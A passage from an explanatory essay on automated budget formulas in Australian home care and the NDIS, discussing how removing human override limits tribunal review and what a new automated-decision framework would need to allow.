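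This ground was narrower than the one in Idaho, where a court held that people must be able to see and contest how their care budgets are scored. But it suits cases in which a reviewer cannot change the algorithm's result, because it challenges the rule that prevents the change. The plaintiffs did not have to prove what was wrong with the formula. However, the state could adopt the same algorithm again after giving proper notice.

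The argument would be harder to make in Australia. The Legislation Act 2003 requires rule-makers to consult first where appropriate, but a failure to consult does not make the rules invalid. Liao reports that the department did not consult providers or consumer advocates before it removed the override. This is politically embarrassing but probably not enough for a court to strike down the Rules. An argument that the Rules omit something the Act requires them to contain would be closer to the Arkansas case and have a better chance.

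### Computed budgets for disability support

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for Australians with permanent and significant disabilities, may raise the same problem. According to Open Forum's *How computers decide who gets care*, it is moving towards computer-guided planning tools that would generate a budget after an assessment of the person's needs. As in home care, the computer would calculate the budget from a human's description of the person.

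Parliament has since changed the law governing the NDIS, as the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *The NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill 2026* confirms. In *Legislation to secure the future of the NDIS passed by the Senate*, the responsible minister, Butler, says the changes clarify how support determinations work and include safeguards for people who need continuous 24-hour care. The disability organisation PWDA has asked the government to reconsider automated assessments and decisions in the scheme, and argues that nobody should hand life-changing decisions to an algorithm without clear human intervention.

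The scheme has traditionally asked whether each support is "reasonable and necessary". A tribunal applying that test can hear from a woman's therapist and decide that she needs eight hours of therapy a month, not four. If a formula fixed her total budget, the tribunal might be able to correct her assessment but not add the four hours. Whether computed budgets limit tribunals in this way will depend on whether officials can depart from the formula's figure. If they can, a tribunal should normally be able to as well.

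An assessor's mistakes would also matter more. Under the older approach, a tribunal can award a support despite a poor assessment if other evidence shows that the woman needs it. Under a fixed formula, she would have to find the wrong answer in the assessment and show that correcting it changes the total. She could hardly do that without seeing the formula or having someone rerun her case.

### The government's plans for automated decisions

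The Australian government is also working on the general framework for automated decisions that the Robodebt royal commission recommended, which is meant to include a clear path to review. That path is not enough if the reviewer cannot change the result. In home care, older people can already seek an internal review and then go to a tribunal, but at each stage the reviewer may be bound by the same formula.

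The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) treats human oversight and accessible review as separate protections. So does Kate Chaney's bill, which would let a person override high-risk decisions. Home-care funding decisions should count as high-risk, because the wrong funding level can leave someone without help to eat or wash.

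A new law that lets officials override a computer only when it has miscalculated will not help the man whose falls the Rules ignore, because the computer has calculated his level correctly. He needs a law that lets an official depart from a correct calculation when the result does not suit his circumstances. The new framework would also have to specify whether this power prevails over rules for a particular programme, such as section 81-10. Otherwise a department could introduce a general right to human override and still tell its staff that their programme's rules do not allow one.
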